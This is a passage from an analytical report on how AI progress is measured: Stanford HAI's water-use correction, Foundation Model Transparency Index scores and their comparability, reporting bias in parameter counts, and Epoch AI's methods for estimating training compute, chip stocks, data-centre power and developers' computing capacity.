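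The April chapter says that a year of answering queries with OpenAI's GPT-4o may use more water than 12 million people drink. The revised report also changed this number, lowering it to 1.2 million.

The later figure of 1.2 million people is right, as the April chapter's own chart shows. The chart puts the annual drinking water of "12 million people" at 1,314,000 kilolitres, which would give each person about 110 litres a year, or only 0.3 litres a day. For 1.2 million people, the same total gives 3 litres each a day, which fits the chart's other value of about one kilolitre per person per year. The same passage also gives GPT-4o's annual water use as 1.3 to 1.6 kilolitres, when the chart shows 1.3 to 1.6 million kilolitres.

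This arithmetic only tests the comparison with drinking water. The water use figure is an estimate, and it could be wrong by more than the people who made it expect.

Stanford HAI seems to have made the correction quietly. On 21 November, the chapter's web version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), had the new figure and the new model counts, with no note that either had changed. The revised report also keeps "April 2026" in its suggested citation, so two authors can cite the same report, with the same date, for figures that differ by a factor of ten.

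### When a tracker closes

The Index prints the date of its data snapshot. Without the two dates, a reader couldn't tell whether the count of American models had changed because of new data or because of a typing error. The published charts don show which models were new and which had only had a country added. But anyone can download Epoch AI's database, and a researcher who had saved the files from 12 February and 22 April could find out by comparing them line by line.

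A snapshot preserves any mistakes and doesn't show why an entry changed. A change log could record the reason, but Epoch AI uses its log for changes to the documentation, not for added or edited models. Archived web pages can prove that a figure used to be different, as they do for the water comparison, but only if somebody saved the page before it changed.

All of these tools depend on the tracker still running. Papers with Code was a free website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and ranked models by their benchmark results. Its owner, Meta, shut it down in July 2025. Copies of its data survive, so researchers can still look up which model led a given benchmark when the site closed.

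The copies can't supply later results, though. Somebody else could restart the league tables, but they would have to decide again which results to accept and which versions of a test to treat as the same. If their decisions differed from the old ones, the indicator's new values wouldn't be comparable with its past values, even though all the past values were preserved. Epoch AI's database would face the same problem on a larger scale, because its count of notable models depends partly on staff judgement, which a spreadsheet doesn't fully record.

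A closure can also affect trackers that are still open. Epoch AI lists Papers with Code among the sources it used to find models. Epoch AI's staff have other ways to find new ones, but if they now miss some that the site would have led them to, the count will be slightly lower, and the Index will make it look as if developers released fewer models.

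## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the loss of published information

A tracker can stay open and still lose data, because it depends on what developers publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much leading developers publish about their main models. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched it in October 2023, and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) hosts it. It is separate from the similarly named AI Index, which doesn't score companies.

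### How the index works

The team measures transparency with 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question about what a company discloses. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which introduced the project, describes them as "concrete, specific, and decidable" and gives the example of whether the developer discloses its model's size. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about misuse. Each yes earns one point, so a company earns as much for publishing its terms of use as for disclosing how much computing power it used in training.

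In 2023 the Index team searched the web for what ten companies had published. Since 2024 it has asked companies to write reports that answer every question. The team publishes the final reports, including any information the companies had not disclosed before.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition, and received reports from seven. They wrote the reports themselves for six more companies that they considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude also searched for information. On average, it found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight.

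Two team members then score each answer separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company sees its draft score and has a week to make an initial response, in which it can correct mistakes, dispute the scoring, or disclose more. These exchanges raised the average 2025 score by nearly ten points, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. A score therefore partly reflects how much work a company was willing to put in.

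### What companies disclosed when asked

The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, on the same 100 indicators. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the rise to asking developers for reports. They wrote to 19 developers, and 14 took part. These 14 released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of the 21-point rise.

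Some of the new information was the kind a stocktake would need. Six companies released new details about the computing power they had used for training, and four about the energy. For the first time, AI21 Labs and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, published the carbon emissions from training their models, which were 200 to 300 tonnes for one and 207 tonnes for the other. The companies had about a month to write their first reports, so they probably had many of these figures already or could work them out quickly. Some of the information may have been missing earlier only because nobody had sent the companies a list of questions.

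The request was much less effective at getting companies to disclose information they wanted to keep private. AI21 Labs gained 50 points between the two editions, while OpenAI gained one. Companies earned 20% of the available points for giving outsiders access to training data in the first edition, but only 7% in the second. No company earned a point for reporting how much people used its model or in which countries.

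There was also no comparison group of companies that the team hadn't asked, and the 14 had chosen to take part. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report in 2024, and 30% agreed in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined in 2025. Wan and colleagues report that one company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer and another said its team was too busy, without saying which companies gave these reasons. An international body would have more standing than a university team, but if it could only ask for reports, companies could refuse just as easily.

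### How much of the 2025 fall is real

In 2025 the average score fell to 40.69, reported as 40 in the paper's summary and 41 on the website. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney had the lowest scores, at 14 each. Stanford HAI announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

However, the 2025 edition covered a different set of companies. The table shows how scores changed for the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025.

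| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Index team |
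| Average of the nine | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | |

The average for these nine developers fell by about 6 points. The other 11 points of the 17-point overall drop come from developers joining and leaving the index. The five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, and one of them, a partnership of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, had the top score of 85. The four that joined, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, averaged 21.5.

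The index team wrote the 2025 reports for two of the nine companies, Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own in 2024. In 2025, reports by the team scored about half as much on average as reports by companies. Mistral's fall of 37 points also reflects a change of product, since in 2024 the team scored a model that anyone could download and in 2025 it scored a closed one. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years averaged 56 in 2024 and 54 in 2025. Of these, IBM and Writer gained a combined 47 points, while the other five lost a combined 60.

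The questions changed even more than the companies did. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the team reworked the other 36, making several of them stricter. A company used to earn a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for. Other changes made points easier to get. Companies now have to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, and a company that lacks a figure can earn the point by naming the supplier that has it. A 2025 score therefore can't be converted to the 2024 scale. But IBM and Writer did much better on the new questions than on the old ones, so the stricter standard doesn't fully explain why the other seven companies lost points.

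The best evidence of real withdrawal comes from individual answers. Wan and colleagues compared what the same companies had disclosed on the same subjects in each year, and found several cases where a company had given a fact in 2024 and withheld it in 2025:

- AI21 Labs had reported its training compute (6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP), the energy used and the size of its training data, but gave none of these for its next model.
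- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, but named nobody in 2025.
- Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had published one for Llama 2.

The older figures are still public. What ended was the series, because the companies didn't publish the same facts about their newer models.

A lost point doesn't always mean that a useful number is no longer published. In 2024 Meta said it had trained its model on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of chip time, 7.38 million, but not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues list this as a partial loss. The hours are more useful for estimating training compute, because the number of chips is of little use without the length of the training run.

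Some companies did withdraw information, but the 17-point drop greatly overstates how much. The six companies with scores in all three editions still averaged more in 2025 (43) than in 2023 (36), though less than in 2024 (54).

The low level of disclosure is a bigger problem for a stocktake than its decline. In 2025 companies earned 69% of the points for their rules on acceptable use, but only 26% for computing power and its environmental effects, and 25% for usage data. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the main facts about the environmental impact of building their models. Reviewers would need quantities like these to follow a trend, but companies disclose much less about them than about their policies.

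Wan and colleagues expected new European rules on training data to raise scores from 2026, but no 2026 edition of the index seems to have appeared by early December. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026), *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, is the journal version of the 2025 paper, not a new round of scoring.

### Why developers stopped publishing

Leading developers used to routinely publish the size of their models. Some labels on Stanford HAI's charts still include it, such as "GPT-3 175B", "Megatron-Turing NLG 530B" and "PaLM (540B)", where B stands for billions of parameters. OpenAI broke with this practice in its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023. It gave test results but withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training data, citing competition and safety. Google and Anthropic have also withheld such details.

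Developers also release training code less often than they used to. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any. Of the 95 models for 2025 in Stanford HAI's April count, 80 were released without their training code and only four with open-source code.

Companies most readily cite competition as their reason for withholding information. Anthropic told the index team that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. Google argued that publishing a model's training compute alongside its architecture and a summary of its data could help competitors work out its methods. It also said that a model's total cost was highly confidential.

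IBM shows that a company can publish this information. It earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its model, and put the total cost at $10 million: $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for early experiments, the main training run and later refinement. Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that disclosure is largely a matter of choice. They are right up to a point, but IBM's model has only 8 billion parameters, and a rival would learn little from it about how to build a frontier model. The developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclose the least about it. IBM's openness doesn't show that OpenAI or Google could be equally open without giving more away to rivals.

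Google also cites security, saying that details of training data could help attackers "poison" it by planting material that makes a model misbehave, and that details of computing power could help them reverse-engineer the model. Outsiders can't easily judge these risks. But Google and Anthropic both describe how they protect their models from being copied by thieves, and that information seems at least as sensitive as the total computing power used.

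Legal exposure may be the strongest reason for companies to keep their training data secret, though they rarely cite it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company could face claims if its data turned out to contain copyrighted, private or illegal material. Anthropic has since settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Companies have a similar reason to keep safety test results private, because a published list of a model's risks could help someone who later sues over harm it caused.

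These reasons don't include difficulty collecting the numbers, although Google says the industry lacks standard methods for reporting environmental impact. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) argues that companies already know their training compute because they need it for regulators, and could publish it the same day. She quotes the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who both called for more openness in September 2026.

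That month Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives new figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Outsiders could hardly have obtained these figures otherwise. But Anthropic chose the measures and can stop publishing them at any time.

### What silence does to a trend

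Suppose that five developers report the sizes of their largest models as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, an average of 6.2. The next year, every model stays the same size, but the developers of the two largest models stop reporting. The average of the remaining three figures is 2.3, so a chart of reported averages would show a fall of more than 60%.

Growth doesn't necessarily make up for this. If all five models double in size in the second year, the three sizes still reported are 2, 4 and 8, so their average is 4.7 and the chart still shows a fall.

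| | Sizes reported | Reported average | Largest reported | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: all five report | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 6.2 | 16 | 6.2 |
| Year 2: no growth, two largest silent | 1, 2, 4 | 2.3 | 4 | 6.2 |
| Year 2: all double, two largest silent | 2, 4, 8 | 4.7 | 8 | 12.4 |

Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. When the largest developers stop reporting, the average is always too low. If two developers chosen at random had stopped instead, the average could be too high or too low, but the errors would cancel out over many such draws.

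A reviewer could avoid finding a false decline by comparing only the three developers that reported in both years. In the second case, their average rises from 2.3 to 4.7, which correctly shows a doubling. But this comparison leaves out the two largest developers, which might have grown tenfold. Adding more small developers wouldn't help either, and would lower the average further.

Developers are also disclosing fewer parameter counts, so data that once covered most leading models is increasingly limited to downloadable ones. Reported counts plateaued near one trillion after 2022, which Stanford HAI says probably understates real growth. Developers of downloadable models are among those that still report counts, and they could hardly hide them, since anyone with the files can count the parameters. In the 2025 transparency index, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned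 no points for basic information about the model.

Even downloadable models come with incomplete information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included a full description of how its training data was put together.

It is harder to say whether the largest models of undisclosed size have kept growing. Stanford HAI contrasts the flat published parameter counts with estimates of training compute, which have continued to rise. But training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as model size. A developer could use ten times as much compute by training a model of the same size on ten times as much text. The rise in compute is therefore compatible with either a plateau in model size or fast growth. The published counts don't show which has happened, so a stocktake shouldn't use them as evidence that frontier models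 have stopped growing.

The bias also affects comparisons between countries. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the sizes of their downloadable models, while several leading American developers keep their models' sizes secret. A ranking by largest reported model could therefore put China ahead simply because its companies publish more. Stanford HAI gives a similar warning about training compute. Estimates put American models ahead, but their developers haven't reported the figures that would confirm it.

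Training compute could become the next misleading data series. Ritchie reports that about half of the models in the Epoch AI data lack a figure for it, and that most of these are frontier models. None of the leading models has a figure from its developer, and almost none of those released in the past year has even a rough estimate. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, explains why the gap matters: if progress comes mainly from more computing power, shortages of chips and electricity could slow it, but if it comes mainly from better methods, those limits matter less. A chart that seemed to level off because the largest models were missing would make better methods look more important than they are, and could lead governments to misjudge which limits might slow progress.

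### A point for disclosing, whether or not it is true

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is correct. Wan and colleagues describe how they find information, match it to a question and agree on a score, but they don't describe checking any figure against other evidence. IBM received a point for stating that its model cost $10 million, and would have received it for a false figure too, as long as the answer looked complete. The high rate of agreement between scorers shows only that two people read an answer in the same way.

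Bommasani and colleagues justify asking the companies partly by arguing that companies know their own models best and have a strong incentive to present themselves well. This is a good reason to expect complete answers but a weaker one to expect accurate answers, since the same incentive could lead a company to choose the most flattering version of a number. Different versions can vary widely without any of them being false. For Llama 4, Meta reported emissions of 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent based on where it used the electricity, and zero after counting its purchases of clean energy.

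A yes-or-no score also hides differences in precision. In 2024 AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025 it said "about 1,500 processors", roughly 60% of them from Nvidia, and the vaguer answer didn't lower its score.

Stanford HAI and CRFM have partnerships with Google and IBM, two of the companies the index scores, and Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose both facts, and say that the partnerships didn't affect the results and that Klyman left the project once the scores were final. Readers can check the scoring because the team publishes each company's answers along with the team's reasons for giving or refusing each point. The answers themselves are much harder to check, since for many of them the only other evidence is in the company's own records.

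## Training compute and chips: how Epoch AI estimates what is not published

Epoch AI uses a developer's own figure for training compute when it can find one. Otherwise its staff estimate the figure by one of three methods, using evidence such as how many chips the training used and for how long, or the model's size and test scores. Notes in the database explain how they reached each estimate.

### Three methods for one model

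The method Epoch AI's staff prefer is to count the operations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about another 4 FLOP. Together that makes 6:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

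If a developer trains a model on the same text twice, that text counts twice. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. A hypothetical model with 10<sup>12</sup> active parameters and 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> training tokens would need 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

An outsider who doesn't know a model's size may know something about its hardware. In that case:

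training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the chips' actual speed as a share of their peak speed. In large training runs it is typically 30–50%, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose the developer of the invented model used 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so at 35% utilisation the total is about 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

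The two results are within 13% of each other. That would be good evidence for the estimates if the model's size and the chip count came from different sources. If the developer supplied all the inputs, it would show only that the developer's numbers are consistent. Comparing the results would then expose a typing mistake but not a careful exaggeration.

Counting operations is usually more accurate because it needs no guess about utilisation. Over the typical range of utilisation, the hardware estimate for the invented model runs from 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 3.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. An outsider who guesses the wrong number format can also be off by a factor of two, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100 for its 2020 model ImageGPT. Epoch AI's staff assumed 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation,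 which gave 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for outsiders to use both methods. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* multiplies 37 billion active parameters by 14.8 trillion tokens and by 6 to get about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Training would have taken about 55 days on the 2,048 Nvidia H800s that DeepSeek reported using. These figures imply that the chips ran at about 23% of their peak speed. That is low but believable for a mixture-of-experts model, because its chips have to exchange a lot of data, and Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs. An outsider who knew only the chips and the time, and assumed 30–50% of peak speed, would have overestimated V3's training compute by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. Outsiders can easily check V3's parameter count but must rely on DeepSeek for the number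 of tokens.

When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI estimates the training compute mainly from benchmark scores. For each of many benchmarks, it plots the scores of models whose training compute it knows against that compute and fits an S-shaped curve. It then uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the score of the developer's model. It combines these estimates with anything it knows about the developer's chips.

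This method assumes that different developers get about the same performance from the same compute, which is often untrue. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 but did much worse on benchmarks, so a curve fitted to Llama models would have overestimated V3's compute. To estimate compute for the leading models of 2024, Epoch's staff used only models at least roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family. They also warn against using these estimates to study whether more compute leads to better scores, since the method already assumes that it does.

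### What the confidence labels mean

Epoch AI labels each record "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative" to show how far off its figures might be. The true value should lie, with 90% probability, within a factor of 3 for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and about 30 for "Speculative". The label applies to whichever of the model's training compute, parameter count and amount of training data is most uncertain, so a record with a reliable compute figure can still get a low-confidence label if the amount of data is a guess.

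Epoch AI labels a compute figure Confident if the developer reported it, or if Epoch estimated it from hardware details and only the utilisation is missing. MedBERT, a medical language model, is rated Likely because its developers said they trained it on one V100 for a week but did not say which number format they used, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. GPT-4 is rated Speculative because its estimate depends on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time.

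Some AI laws apply only to models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The table shows what each label would mean for the invented model, whose central estimate is 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Label | 90% range, in FLOP | Chance that the model is above 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 7.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | About 90% |
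| Likely (factor of 10) | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> | About 73% |
| Speculative (factor of 30) | 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 7.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | About 66% |

A regulator who treated the model as above the threshold would have about a one in four chance of being wrong with a Likely estimate, and a one in ten chance even with a Confident estimate.

Errors in individual estimates have less effect on trends across many models, because some estimates are too high and others too low. But if Epoch's staff assumed 40% utilisation for every model and the industry's real average was 25%, the hardware-based estimates would be too high on average, and adding more models wouldn't correct that.

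### Counting the world's chips

Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI chips mostly from financial data. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing products every quarter. Epoch AI's staff divide that revenue among chip types, mainly using Nvidia executives' statements on earnings calls, and then divide each part by an average price. From February to October 2025, this revenue came to $111 billion. At an average of $35,000 a chip, that would be about 3.2 million chips.

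Nvidia is accountable to investors for the revenue figure, but the prices come from analysts and the press and are much less certain. Reported prices for an H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some sources give the price of the chip alone and others give its share of the price of a complete server.

Estimating how many chips Google has, which it calls TPUs, takes more steps. Google doesn't publish the number, but it buys them through the chip company Broadcom, which reported about $20 billion in AI chip revenue for 2025. Around 65% of that came from custom AI processors, and Google probably accounted for about 90% of that share, or about $12 billion. To get a price per chip, Epoch's staff estimate what each chip costs to make and add Broadcom's profit margin, which they put at 50–65%. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at the lower margin and about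 $2,860 at the higher one, so the same revenue would mean 30% fewer chips at the higher margin.

Changing such assumptions can change the estimate considerably. In January 2026, without any new disclosures, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36% after experts commented on which versions Google was buying. Its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%.

Epoch AI also estimates how many chips the industry could have made, using TSMC's revenue from silicon wafers, its capacity for packaging chips, and disclosures by memory makers. These are still company figures, but from different companies, so they provide a partial check on the sales estimate. If the chips Epoch AI thinks Nvidia and the others sold needed more wafers than TSMC could have produced, the sales estimate would have to be wrong.

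The estimated world total of AI compute has also changed. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put it at over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Stanford's AI Index later gave 17.1 million for the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives roughly 20 million. Different cut-off dates may explain part of the gap.

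These totals count chips sold, some of which are not yet running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025. If it takes six months, about 12 million were. Anyone doing a stocktake would have to specify whether they are counting chips sold or chips running, because that choice affects the total more than a year of small corrections would.

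### Data centres from above

Chips need buildings, electricity and cooling, which are hard to hide at this scale. Epoch AI finds large AI data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then buys more detailed images of them. Modern AI data centres are recognisable by the rows of cooling units outside or on the roof, the backup generators beside the building, and the electrical substation nearby.

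The staff also use the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers can use, because nearly all of that power ends up as heat. They count the units and their fans, measure them, and estimate their capacity from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. A second source is the local air quality permit that American data centres normally need for their diesel generators. The application often gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. The company writes the application, but the authority that receives it can refuse the permit.

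For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI's staff used six sources for the power capacity of each building, including direct reports and their own estimates from the cooling equipment and the chips. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the staff settled on 147. That number is based on several separate kinds of evidence, which is unusual among AI indicators.

Estimating a site's computing capacity from its power is less reliable. A satellite image can't show which chips are inside, and newer chips do much more work per watt. The staff usually assume that a company installed the chips it was buying about three months earlier, based on Epoch AI's own estimates of who owns which chips. The satellite images are therefore good independent evidence of a site's power, but any mistake in the chip data would also affect the estimate of its computing capacity.

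### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity, so knowing who owns the chips isn't enough to tell how much capacity each developer can use. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced a dataset that estimates the capacity of five leading developers. The table gives the estimates for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), in millions of H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired.

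| Developer | Estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's disclosure of its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Estimate of Google's chips, and a judgement about DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Estimate of Meta's chips, and a judgement about the lab's share |
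| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | SpaceX's statements and filings, and satellite images |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's 2025 disclosure that it would have about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of that year, up from 0.6 a year earlier. OpenAI is the only one of the five companies that has published its power capacity over time. It didn't say clearly whether the 1.9 gigawatts covered only the computers or also the cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI's staff think there is a 90% chance that it covered only the computers. If it also covered the other equipment, OpenAI would have had only slightly more than a million H100-equivalents.

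They then work out which chips used the power. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts. A chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 system draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. With 1.9 gigawatts, OpenAI could run about 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200 chips to match 2.3 million H100s. The staff assume that OpenAI added the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, so their estimate falls between those two figures.

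A second calculation, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million, very close to the first. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 506,000 based on spending and 384,000 based on power. The spending data come from press reports, so they provide a more useful check than repeating the power figure, but both numbers probably originated inside OpenAI. On this estimate, OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide at the end of 2025.

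The estimate for Anthropic comes from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of power. Because OpenAI had an interest in how its rival looked to investors, Epoch's staff gave this number a wider margin of error. Satellite images and Amazon's statements partly support it. They suggest that an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held the equivalent of about 470,000 H100 chips, and Anthropic also rents chips elsewhere. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, while its power, according to the memo, was about 74% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, growth late in the year or a mistake in the memo could explain the difference.

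For Google and Meta, Epoch AI's staff have to estimate how each company divides its chips. Google's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning capacity served its cloud business in 2025, but that half includes some use of DeepMind's models. The staff put DeepMind's overall share at 32–67%, with "significant guesswork", so OpenAI's narrow lead over DeepMind in the table could easily be wrong. They assume that Meta's AI lab used between 33% and 80% of Meta's chips, a range they call "vibe-sy", and that the rest went to systems that choose posts and adverts.

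### Share-offering documents

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to publish its finances, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Several AI developers have now published theirs. Documents from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, show how much each spent on computing for research and development.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this spending with what the companies' released models would have cost to train. They took each model's training compute from Epoch AI's database, converted it into chip hours, and priced those hours at $1.50 to $3. The results were as follows:

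- MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year, of which final training runs took about 22.6%.
- Z.ai spent $216 million over a year, of which they took about 12.3%.
- OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, of which they took about 9.6%, according to an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

The rest went to experiments, training data generation, and models that the companies never released. An assessment that counted only the training compute of released models would therefore miss most of the compute that developers pay for to make them.

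The exact shares are uncertain because only the total spending comes from the two share-offering documents. Denain and Wu had to guess the cost of Hailuo 02, a MiniMax video model, at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would fall to 12.2%. Z.ai's total excludes hardware it owns. The shares are also of spending, and final training runs probably account for a larger share of operations because chips are idle more often during experiments.

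American filings contain similar information. SpaceX's share-offering document puts the combined capacity of its two Colossus data centres near Memphis at about one gigawatt, which helps Epoch AI's staff interpret satellite images of the sites. The staff can also use one company's filing to estimate another's spending. In early 2026 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that only two customers had each accounted for more than 10% of its $2 billion in quarterly revenue. Those two were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, so the staff concluded that Meta was paying CoreWeave at most $200 million a quarter, about a third of the average rate in their contract.

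Before October 2026, outsiders knew Anthropic's computing costs mainly from press reports. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, for example, used The Information's reporting. Then Anthropic published a share-offering document. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the document puts computing costs at $5.6 billion for the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, including infrastructure.

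To estimate how many chips such spending would rent, a reviewer still needs a price. In its estimate for 2024, Epoch AI assumed that Anthropic paid $1.50 to $2.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent. At those prices, $5.6 billion would rent between 1.0 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents for a quarter. The filing therefore gives a firm figure for spending but supports only a rough estimate of computing. Its great advantage is that a listed company has to keep reporting its finances, whereas it can stop publishing technical reports.

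### When a disclosure tested the estimate

In a few cases a company's figure makes it possible to see how far off an estimate was.

| Quantity | Estimate | Disclosed figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training DeepSeek-R1, beyond V3 | $1 million | $294,000 | 3.4 times too high |
| Amazon Trainium2 chips, end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 1.8 times too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell chips, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
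| Nvidia Hopper chips, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Anthropic's computing costs, second quarter of 2026 | About $6 billion | $5.6 billion | 7% too high |
| Cooling capacity of a Google building in Omaha | 210.5 megawatts | About 212 megawatts | Under 1% too low |

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training V3 further. In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated the cost of this extra training without knowing how many questions and answers DeepSeek had used in each step, and it warned that this could double the result. Later that year DeepSeek published a figure of $294,000 in the journal *Nature*, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. That figure can't include the training of V3, which alone would have cost over $5 million. At $2 an hour, $294,000 pays for about 12 days on the 512 chips that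 DeepSeek reported. Nobody outside the company has measured those hours, so Epoch AI's estimate can be compared only with DeepSeek's own claim.

Trainium2 is Amazon's own AI chip. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated the total number of Trainium2 chips from the size of two data centres that held about a million of them. A month later, Amazon said that over 1.4 million had "landed". If the count for the two sites was right, they held about 70% of all Trainium2 chips, not the 40% implied by the estimate. Epoch AI had apparently interpreted the physical evidence fairly well but misjudged how many chips were elsewhere. It lowered its estimate in March.

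The two Nvidia results look better than they should because Epoch AI's staff used Nvidia's own sales figures to adjust their price assumptions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave those figures in late 2025, before Epoch AI published its model. In January the staff fixed a programming mistake that had been lowering the count. The fix pushed the estimate for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, further above Nvidia's figure, so they raised the assumed prices and the count barely changed. The Hopper estimate is close to Nvidia's figure partly because of these price adjustments.

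The Anthropic figure is a check on press reports of the company's planned spending, not on a calculation by Epoch AI. The comparison suggests that such reports can be fairly accurate, at least for this company and quarter.

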